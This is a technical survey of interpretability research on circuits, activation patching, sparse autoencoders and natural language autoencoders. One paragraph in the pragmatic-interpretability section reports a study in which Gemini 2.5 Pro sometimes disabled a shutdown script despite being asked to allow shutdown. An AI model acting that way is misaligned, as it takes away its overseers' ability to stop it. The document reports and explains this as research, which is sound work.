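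"Backup" suggests heads that wait until they are needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of these components are active all along and push against the main signal. They vary the strength λ of that signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no preference between the answers) to −1 (the signal from the opposite prompt), and measure a later component's contribution to the correct answer:

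E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own = 0.1 and γ = −0.3. The component contributes −0.2 in a normal run and +0.1 when the signal is removed. A researcher who only compared the two runs would conclude that the component had started compensating for the missing signal, although neither coefficient had changed.

Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied true-or-false judgements in four larger models, where 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the effects at intermediate strengths fairly well. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could reach followed such a line, and all seven had negative γ. Wang and colleagues had seen hints of this when one negative name mover began to favour the correct name after they disabled the ordinary ones. Reduced opposition from later components is now the more likely explanation for much of the compensation,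 but the evidence from this circuit comes from only seven heads, and earlier researchers had concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single cause.

Computation earlier in the sentence comes closer to being necessary. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes removing small subspaces, sets of directions in the activations, at two tokens. In GPT-2 small, removing the subspace at the second "John" lowered the score to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while removing the one at the last token left it at 0.83. In five other models, neither removal alone lowered the score below 0.72, but both together lowered it to 0.55 or less. So GPT-2 small seems to depend heavily on what it computes at the repeated name, which is consistent with the finding that S-inhibition heads tend to attend there.

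Wang and colleagues' claim that the name movers copy the correct name in normal runs still holds. They never made the stronger claim that the model needs the name movers, which is false.

### Patching one direction

Replacing a head's whole output changes all the information the head passes on, so researchers who want to isolate one variable, such as the position of the repeated name, often patch a single direction in the activations instead. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that patching a direction can change the model's output as expected even though the model never uses that direction, which they called an interpretability illusion.

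In a toy example, an activation has two entries, (x, y). The entry x is 1 when "John" comes first and −1 when "Mary" does, but later layers don't use it. They read only y, which is 0 on every ordinary prompt, so the model normally gets its answer through another pathway. Patching the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from a prompt with activation (−1, 0) into one with activation (1, 0) changes the projection onto v from 1/√2 to −1/√2. This adds −√2 times v, which is (−1, −1), to the activation, giving (0, −1). Later layers now read y = −1, and the answer may flip.

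Patching x or y alone would have had no effect, because y is the same in both prompts and nothing in the model uses x. Patching the combined direction has an effect only because it converts a difference in x into a value of y that never occurs in normal use.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion would also condemn explanations that most people would accept, and that the cases found in practice came from the way the directions had been trained and tested. They have a point about the definition, since a model may spread a real variable over several parts that do little separately. But the toy example still shows that an effect on the output is not enough. A researcher should also check whether the part that later layers read varies with the concept on ordinary prompts. In the example, v would fail this check because y never varies.

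This criticism mostly does not apply to the original circuit, because Wang and colleagues patched whole heads rather than training a direction to produce the effect they wanted. But they still mixed activations from two runs, which can put the model into states it would never reach by itself. According to Lin and Liu, activation patching relies on assumptions that Wang and colleagues left unstated, including that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. Because this model has backup heads, that assumption cannot be taken for granted.

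### What replaces a missing head

Every ablation has to put something in place of the head's output. Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found in 2024 that faithfulness scores depend heavily on this choice. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, have now measured the effect on the same 26 heads. They normalise faithfulness as

F = (circuit score − empty-circuit score) / (model score − empty-circuit score)

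so that 1 means the circuit does as well as the model and 0 means it does no better than having every head ablated. With mean ablation F was 0.956. With resampling, which fills in outputs from one other sentence with three different names, it was 0.644. A plausible reason is that an average is a quiet background, whereas a single sentence brings in misleading information about its own names. Neither figure is wrong, but "the circuit is 96 per cent faithful" means little unless the ablation comes with it.

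Zhang and colleagues also examined the 884 sentences, out of 100,000, that GPT-2 got wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit chose the same name as the model in 99.5 per cent of the cases the model got right, but in only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. In the rest of the cases the model got wrong, the circuit chose the correct name. An average score barely reflects this disagreement because the model's errors are so rare.

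Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the missing computations by adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit. On a separate test set, the circuit's agreement with the model's errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. With random additions of the same kind, agreement on errors reached 41.3 per cent at most. Some of the added heads passed on information about the object being given. When Zhang and colleagues took that information from a version of the sentence with "snack" in place of, say, "bone", 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors became correct answers.

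On Wang and colleagues' account, GPT-2 small finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other, so the object shouldn't matter. This still describes how the model usually succeeds, but it doesn't explain most of the failures, which are what someone looking for a fault would care about.

### Other circuits that fit

Even when a circuit passes every test, other circuits may explain the network's behaviour equally well. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could search the possible explanations exhaustively. They found that many different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour perfectly, and that a single circuit could fit more than one algorithm. Exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true, shows why this is possible. It can be computed as "A or B, and not both" or as "A without B, or B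 without A". Both methods always give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so behaviour alone cannot identify the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found that intervening on the network's internals did not always identify it either.

From the beginning, the full indirect-object circuit had an alternative, a 13-head version that scored closer to the model. But a narrow enough question can have a unique answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many heads must be swapped at the last token to flip GPT-2 small's answer. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in which name was repeated, copied the chosen heads' outputs from the first prompt to the second, and counted a success if the model then preferred the first prompt's answer. A set of three heads succeeded in over 90 per cent of 2,048 prompt pairs. None of the 144 single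 heads or 10,296 pairs of heads did. Among all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, only one set of three worked.

He and colleagues stress that "some set of three suffices" and "no smaller set suffices" need different evidence. One example proves the first claim, but proving the second requires ruling out every smaller set. Even both claims together don't show that three heads do the task, because the swap flips an answer that earlier heads helped to produce and doesn't test whether the model could do the task without the three.

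The result is also specific to one trained model. The researchers repeated the experiment on five models with the same architecture and training recipe but different random starting points. All were at least 98.9 per cent accurate. Two heads were enough in every model at a threshold of 90 per cent, but some models needed three at 95 per cent. In one model, the number needed went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed. It would therefore have been wrong to claim that "GPT-2-type models solve this task with three heads".

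Estimates from small samples add to the uncertainty. He and colleagues prove that a test with error rate α needs on average at least ln(1/α)/D interventions before it can certify a true claim. For a claim that some set succeeds more often than a threshold τ, when the best set succeeds at rate μ,

D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.9, a set that works 95 per cent of the time takes at least about 180 interventions to certify, and one that works 92 per cent of the time takes at least about 1,260. Researchers usually test each candidate on a fixed batch and report the best. With batches of 100 prompts, this method endorsed claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time.

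These retests strengthen the 2022 claim of sufficiency by adding an exact threshold and an exhaustive search. They do not support the idea that the published 26 heads are the only correct way to define the circuit.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

Causal abstraction is the most general theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and maps the network's activations to them. Suppose one variable is the position of the repeated name. In the "Mary and John" sentence, its value is "second", so the algorithm drops the second name and outputs "Mary". If she replaces that value with "first", taken from another sentence, the algorithm outputs "John". She then makes the corresponding swap in the network's activations and checks whether the network also outputs "John". If the network's and the algorithm's outputs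 agree over many pairs of sentences, the network implements the algorithm under that mapping.

Whether the algorithm matches the network then depends on which mappings she allows. She might assign each variable to particular heads or to a direction, or let a second neural network learn an arbitrary reversible function of the activations. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights. These models could not do the indirect-object task, yet the mappings aligned them with an algorithm for it.

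This is possible because an untrained network still produces different activations for different sentences. A flexible enough mapping can identify the sentence from its activations, compute which name is repeated, and return that as the variable. After a swap, it can select whichever activations make the remaining layers output the desired name. The mapping then solves the task, and the network contributes little more than a code for its input. Newman's objection to structural claims, that any structure can be found in a system given enough freedom in how to read it, applies here almost unchanged.

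This result does not apply to the circuit of Wang and colleagues because their mapping was fixed. They assigned each role to particular heads and copied those heads' outputs without transforming them, so the procedure could not have computed the answer itself. The result does not apply to the swaps by He and colleagues for the same reason. For claims that rely on a learned mapping, there is no agreed limit on how flexible the mapping may be. Restricting it to linear directions prevents the trivial matches but assumes that the model stores its variables that way. One safeguard that takes little extra work is to train the same kind of mapping on a copy of the model with random weights. If the untrained copy matches the algorithm about as well, the score is not evidence of anything the model learned.

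## Whether the features found by sparse autoencoders are the model's own

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a larger model's activations to break them down into units, which many interpretability papers call features. Ideally, each unit stands for one thing. GPT-2's designers built the attention heads in the indirect-object circuit into the model, whereas SAE features come from a separate training run. A researcher who finds a "harmful request" feature therefore has to show that it belongs to the model and isn't a product of the SAE or the text she used.

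### How the method works

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition. A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others, and this causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are present at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It takes a list of activations h, computes a (usually longer) list of units z, and rebuilds the activations from them:

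z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. The function σ sets small or negative values to zero, which leaves most units inactive. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that direction in the rebuilt activations. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty that grows as more units are active or as their values rise, and λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for a sparser code. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest units. Neither term refers to concepts or depends on what the model's later layers do with h, so a claim that a unit matches a concept or a step in the model's computation needs separate evidence.

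Early results raised hopes that the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the model's own. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and found units for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) credit that study with the conjecture that a large enough SAE might find a model's "true features". In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied the method to a commercial chat model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using SAEs with up to 34 million units. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they fixed it at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge. The model could also name every London borough, but the largest SAE had units for only about 60 per cent of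 them, which the team took as a sign that many more features remained to be found.

### Some features or all of them

That last inference depends on an assumption that Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, questioned in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He distinguished a weak version of the hypothesis, that some or many of the features a network uses are represented as directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all of them are. Researchers who judge SAE units by the text that activates them usually also assume that each direction has a single meaning people can understand by itself. If the strong version and this second assumption both hold, a long enough list of features describes the model completely, but if only the weak version holds, the list is a useful description of part of it.

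Smith thinks that the evidence for the weak version is good, but that finding many directions does little to show that there is nothing else. One of his examples is a counter in a program's loop, which has a precise job but corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so nobody could work out its meaning from the texts that activate it. Another is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations to help it pick moves. It may choose a move because a long search favoured it, without storing the reason anywhere. Similarly, a model might be able to name a borough without having a direction for that borough.

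The difference matters most for enumerative safety, a strategy in which researchers list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. This strategy requires the strong version of the claim, while finding one example of worrying behaviour requires only the weak version. A developer who finds a deception feature may have learned something, but one who searches 34 million units without finding any can't conclude that the model doesn't deceive.

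### Features in random networks

One way to test whether an explanation reflects what a network learned is to destroy what it learned and see if the explanation changes. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. Some kinds of map changed, as they should, but maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed even after the upper layers were random. These maps mostly traced the edges in the picture, and they had looked convincing because objects have edges. In a second test, the researchers trained classifiers on shuffled labels and checked whether the maps again failed to change.

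Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the idea to SAEs in 2025. They trained SAEs on transformers, the type of network behind language models, whose weights were random, and scored the resulting features with automated descriptions. This is the standard way to label features when there are too many for people to read:

1. Collect passages that activate the feature.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
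3. Give the description to another language model and see how well it predicts the feature's activity on new text.

Features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones. This can happen because text is full of patterns that occur rarely but regularly, such as a particular word or punctuation mark, and a sparse autoencoder can pick these up even from an untrained network's activations. A good score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned, unless features from a random copy of the model score much worse.

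The check doesn't discredit every SAE feature. Increasing the Golden Gate feature's activation changed what Claude wrote about in an intelligible way, which couldn't happen in a network that had never learned to write. But this evidence comes from steering and has the same limits. Joshi and colleagues draw the same distinction for automated descriptions, which at best predict when a feature is active and don't confirm its causal role.

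The descriptions are incomplete even as predictions of activity, because they come from text that activates the feature and don't show which similar text fails to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling each feature's activating examples, and counted how often the feature responded. They gave the model no descriptions, because these were sometimes too general and made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. In an SAE with about a million units, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had description scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 to no more than a fifth. To check whether the passages were at fault, people compared 62 that had failed to activate the feature with the original examples.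 They rated 79 per cent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent for genuine activating examples.

Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. "Many" seems a little strong for 82 out of 1,347, or about 6 per cent, although they had already excluded about four-fifths of their original sample, mostly features that were too rare or that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. One known cause is that the sparsity penalty discourages two units from being active where one will do, so a "maths" feature may not activate on algebra once the SAE has a separate "algebra" feature. A "harmful request" feature could miss some harmful requests in the same way, and readers could not tell this from its description.

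### Other seeds

If SAE features are the model's own units, training a second SAE on the same activations should find them again. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 units, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. The speech-and-music example showed that a sparsity penalty can fail to distinguish between codes that reconstruct the data equally well, and something similar seems to happen here.

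In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 units, on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a feature whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs. Many features came back nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, probably because of the different model and the smaller SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried a stricter one-to-one matching rule and got nearly the same matches, so the choice of rule is unlikely to explain the gap.

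The unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their automated descriptions and in 11.3 per cent of those for stable features, whose descriptions more often referred to phrases. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

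Features that don't reappear when an SAE is retrained might be noise, or each run might describe the same part of activation space with different directions. Suppose one SAE has three perpendicular directions, and another has three that span the same space. If one of the second SAE's directions lies exactly between the first three, its cosine similarity with each of them is 1/√3, or about 0.58. It therefore counts as a feature that the first SAE lacks, even though the two sets of directions can represent the same activations.

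Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this second explanation. Individual unstable features rarely matched between runs, but the subspace they spanned in one run approximated the subspace in another well. They also made artificial data from features they had chosen. Where those features occupied a low-dimensional region, the SAEs recovered the region but not the individual features. SAEs can therefore fail to find true features that exist, so instability doesn't prove that a model has none.

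A structural realist would have more reason to believe in the subspace than in any single feature. Hu and colleagues similarly treat the result as a sign that an explanation can hold at a higher level while its parts change. But the subspace of the unstable features was so large that we learn very little about what the model represents by knowing that a feature lies in it. By one measure of effective dimension, it took up 59 to 65 per cent of the dimensions available, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable features.

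Researchers can also discard the unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and built new SAEs from them. After brief further training, these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs. This is a sensible precaution, but all the runs had the same training data and objective, so anything the data or objective introduces would reappear too. Two flu simulations built on different principles gave Durán and Formanek better grounds for trust than 96 runs of one method can give.

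### Other sizes

The researcher chooses the number of units in an SAE, and this choice changes which features she finds. Bricken and colleagues' base64 feature split into three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. This would be harmless if larger SAEs only divided features more finely.

Leask and colleagues tested that idea by moving units between SAEs, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 units, and added units from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added unit carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the stitched version includes it twice. They found units of both kinds, so the smaller SAEs had missed some information entirely. None of the sizes they tested was an obvious point at which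 to stop adding units.

Some units in the larger SAEs each resembled several units in the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations. To break these units down, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions an existing SAE had learned. The new SAE represented a unit for Einstein as a combination of units for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Combining features in this way can lower the training loss. Smith and Leask et al. both use the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose each has its own perpendicular direction, always at strength 1. An SAE with six units represents a blue square with two of them, and their values add up to 2. An SAE with nine units can have one for every coloured shape. Its "blue square" direction is the sum of blue and square divided by √2, so it represents a blue square with a single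 unit whose value is √2, about 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the nine combinations than for the six features the model really has.

Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find a unique and complete list of indivisible units, and that researchers should choose an SAE's size to suit the task. They leave open whether such a list exists.

### A theory of atomic features

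Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, gave the most developed argument so far that it does. They assume that a model builds the vector f(x) for any text x by adding up a few directions from a fixed list:

f(x) = Az(x)

The M columns of A are the directions, and z(x) gives the amount of each. At most K of these amounts are above zero for any one text. The paper proves that if the texts are varied enough, and the directions satisfy a technical condition that keeps sparse combinations distinguishable, no other list of directions can reproduce the vectors exactly using fewer than K at a time. A list with fewer than M directions would sometimes have to use at least 2K at once.

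The theorem requires every set of K features to occur together in many different proportions. The coloured shapes don't meet this condition, because blue and square always have the same strength and nothing is both blue and red. They are therefore not a counterexample, even though the list of nine combinations needs only one direction at a time and the list of six needs two. If the strengths of blue and square varied independently, a single "blue square" direction could no longer cover all the cases. Under the proof, uniqueness therefore depends on how freely the features of real text combine.

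A second theorem covers SAEs too small to represent all the true features. Under somewhat different conditions, and if the researcher chooses the sparsity well, SAEs should recover more of the true features as they get larger, starting with the most common ones. Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from this theorem and tested them with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 units.

| Prediction | Result |
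|---|---|
| Many features in small SAEs also appear in every larger one | About 70 per cent of features in SAEs with about 4,000 units had matches in all five larger sizes |
| SAEs trained on different text share the features common in both | Pairs trained on five kinds of text shared 26 to 59 per cent, against at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method |
| Broad features that split as SAEs grow return in still larger ones | For word prefixes, places and species, SAEs recovered broad and narrow features best at the two largest sizes, and some broad features disappeared and came back |

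The third prediction was risky because most researchers expected broad features to keep splitting, so its success is real support for the theory. The results also make it harder to argue from instability alone that SAEs have nothing to find.

These results don't yet show that the features are the model's own. Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison. That vector is the model's output, so the model performs no later computation that could use the features. The features could also persist across sizes just because they reflect subjects that recur in text, whichever network processes it. Repeating the tests on an embedding model with random weights would show how much of the 70 per cent depends on training.

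### Comparison with simpler methods

Researchers can also test whether SAE features do anything that simpler tools don't. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues did this for probing in 2025, using 113 datasets. They expected SAE features to help most in difficult conditions, so they tried scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and different kinds of text in training and testing. Probes built on SAE features sometimes did better than ordinary ones on individual datasets. But adding them to a collection of ordinary probes and picking the best probe for each task brought no consistent improvement.

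The best-known comparison of steering methods is AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published the same year. They tried to make two Gemma models write about each of 500 concepts while still following the user's instructions fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, further training of the model came second, and SAEs were not competitive. SAEs were also worse at detecting concepts than a very simple method, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

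SAE steering did poorly in Wu, Arora and colleagues' tests partly because they chose the wrong features. They picked features by their automated descriptions, which are based on the text that activates each feature. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov later pointed out that a feature may respond to a concept in the input without promoting it in the output. When they kept only features with a clear effect on the output, SAE steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

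SAE features could still be real even if a simple method outperforms them. The simpler methods receive labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE has to find it without labels, and a correct but incomplete list of features could easily perform worse under those conditions. The comparisons do weaken the no-miracles argument, which infers that the features are real from their success, because there is less success to explain when subtracting two averages works just as well.

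Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that SAEs did well when the researchers didn't know what was going on in a model and wanted hypotheses. When they already had a concept in mind and wanted to detect or change it, probes and steering vectors worked better. When SAEs are used to suggest hypotheses, it hardly matters whether another run would find the same feature, because researchers can test the hypotheses by other means.

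### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Nanda's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. It found ways to reduce the reconstruction error, but the error stayed well above zero, and the team could not tell how much the improvement mattered. It learned more from its failed prediction that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would work better on new kinds of text, which it mostly did not.

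The team now recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety and then a proxy task, which is a measurable task on a present-day model that tracks progress towards the goal. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a probe, and using more complicated methods only when those fail.

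In one of the team's own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction came first. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They reached this explanation without an SAE, and because they had tested it by changing the prompt, it didn't rest only on what the model had written about itself.

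This approach makes it possible to use a feature without settling whether it is the model's own. Joshi and colleagues place it in a tradition that includes van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. They accept that a method's practical success has some value, but object that success on a proxy task carries over to other tasks only if the evidence identifies what the feature represents. Suppose an SAE feature picks out harmful requests in a test set where every such request mentions a weapon. The feature might represent harmfulness or weapons, and only in the first case will it detect a request for help with fraud. As with other learned features, they recommend data in which one concept changes without the other and, ideally, a mathematical guarantee that the method recovers the right concept. They argue that such a guarantee could also reduce the number of experiments needed, because it doesn't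 depend on the size of the model.

Google DeepMind answers that a proxy task can test an explanation directly. If a single direction controls refusal, for example, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, and researchers can check whether it does. Such a test meets only part of the objection, because it can help to identify one explanation over another only if the two predict different results on at least one of the prompts tried. But a mathematical guarantee has a similar weakness. Joshi and colleagues themselves say that the practical question is whether its assumptions still hold once the model is in use, and no theorem can establish that in advance.

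A second objection, which Google DeepMind also raises, starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss real strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on different kinds of data, and to change the proxy when it stops tracking the goal. Amer (2026), in *Balancing rigor and utility*, broadly supports the approach but says its central gap is that it doesn't explain how anyone would notice the divergence. The goal usually concerns future models, which nobody can test yet. Testing on a second task that nobody has optimised for would expose a method that had merely overfitted to the first, but not a mistake that every available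 task shares, so Amer's criticism still stands on this point.

Other critics think understanding suffers. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that researchers can't pursue both better scores and an understanding of the model, because the first crowds out the second. Amer also discusses a commenter's worry that Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand what their work would be useful for. Google DeepMind concedes that this might be right and that its own staff disagree about the balance. It replies that researchers already favour curiosity-driven work more than its results justify, so the next person to join the field should probably lean towards practical work. It would welcome a complicated method, including full reverse-engineering, that beat the simple ones on a task that matters.

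## Reading activations as text with natural language autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of units that someone still has to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by a team at Anthropic in May 2026, describes a method that produces English directly. The team trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation from the model under study and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and estimates the original activation from them. The team calls the paragraphs an explanation, but "readout" is a safer word because how much they explain is an open question.

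### Training on a round trip

If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the reconstructor's output, training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

The team rescaled every activation to length 1 and took it from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. They reported success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the pair) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

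If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the pair's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The pairs trained on Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective doesn't require z to be true, or even to be English. Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense at first, because the verbaliser receives the activation in a position where it had previously received only words. The team therefore began with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be thinking about there. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Claude saw only the text, so the verbaliser starts out imitating guesses made without access to the activations.

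Reinforcement learning comes next. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several texts about the same activation, and training scores each text by the reconstructor's error and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same texts by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's word choices close to what they were after the warm start. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE went up.

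### How a false sentence earns reward

Suppose the activation comes from a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the verbaliser writes three texts. The first mentions only Korean history and gives an error of 0.30. The second adds the name of a Joseon king who isn't in the passage, and gives 0.24. The third is off topic and gives 0.36. The second text's error is below the average of 0.30, so training makes that text more likely. The king's name is wrong about the passage, but it helps the reconstructor find the right region of activation space. These numbers are invented, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find a readout that cited a Joseon chronicle missing from the passage.

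In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) distinguish identifying a state from describing what it does. Their example is a readout containing two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. Replacing the second with a false account of the state's purpose would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed activation.

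In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained a pair on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using false descriptions written by Claude for the warm start. The pair reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 after a normal warm start, although a Claude model judged 99.3 per cent of its claims implausible. Text with different contents can therefore rebuild the activations about equally well.

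The false descriptions were partly true, since Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly. That may have been enough, because Zhang and Turner reached 0.67 with a pair trained only on each description's final paragraph, which covers the last word. They also found that training removes some kinds of nonsense. When they added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every description, the verbaliser stopped writing it within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor, but a false detail can help if it varies with the activation.

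### How many of the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had a smaller Claude model split the readouts into claims and check them against the passages. Zhang and Turner report that 64 per cent of claims about a passage's theme passed this check, compared with 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage's subject. Claims that also appeared in the readouts for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

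The team therefore advises people to read for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur. This is reasonable, but recurrence is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and go through the same verbaliser. A claim could therefore recur just because the verbaliser tends to produce it. The team tested only claims about the passage, not claims about the model's thinking.

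In another test, they deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, though the results were noisy. This difference should push the verbaliser towards true claims, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Šekrst and Geld point out that deleting false claims related to the passage also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. One would expect both results if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the passage, since true claims are usually the closest.

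Independent results on open models are worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four pairs that Anthropic released. Depending on the model, the passage contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the readouts' claims. The readouts were evidently still very informative, since a language model that saw only the readout could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6 per cent of the time.

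When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner saw the same pattern with a normal warm start, where the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent. The rate stayed flat at Anthropic, possibly because its models were larger or it used a different judge. None of the three teams found that the standard training made a verbaliser with a normal warm start more truthful.

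Changing the reward helps somewhat. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A text that rules out up and down halves the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the text gets no reward. Lek and colleagues instead gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and asked it to remove the noise. A text then gets a reward for ruling out a candidate that the noisy copy leaves possible. With this method, which they call Flow-NLA, 61 to 73 per cent of claims on the three models were unsupported or contradicted, down from 78 to 84 per cent, and the readouts were about as useful as before.

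### One wrong word

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether reconstruction can at least pick out the true account of an activation from several candidates. Each candidate was passed through the reconstructor, and the result was compared with the real activation. The activation's own readout produced a closer match than readouts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. A language model then rewrote each readout with one claim changed, for example "trademark" to "copyright". The original produced a closer match than these altered versions only 60.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 47 to 73), where chance is 50 per cent.

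A single false claim in the readout increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. A good reconstruction score is therefore strong evidence that a readout belongs to this activation, but almost no evidence that any particular word in it is correct.

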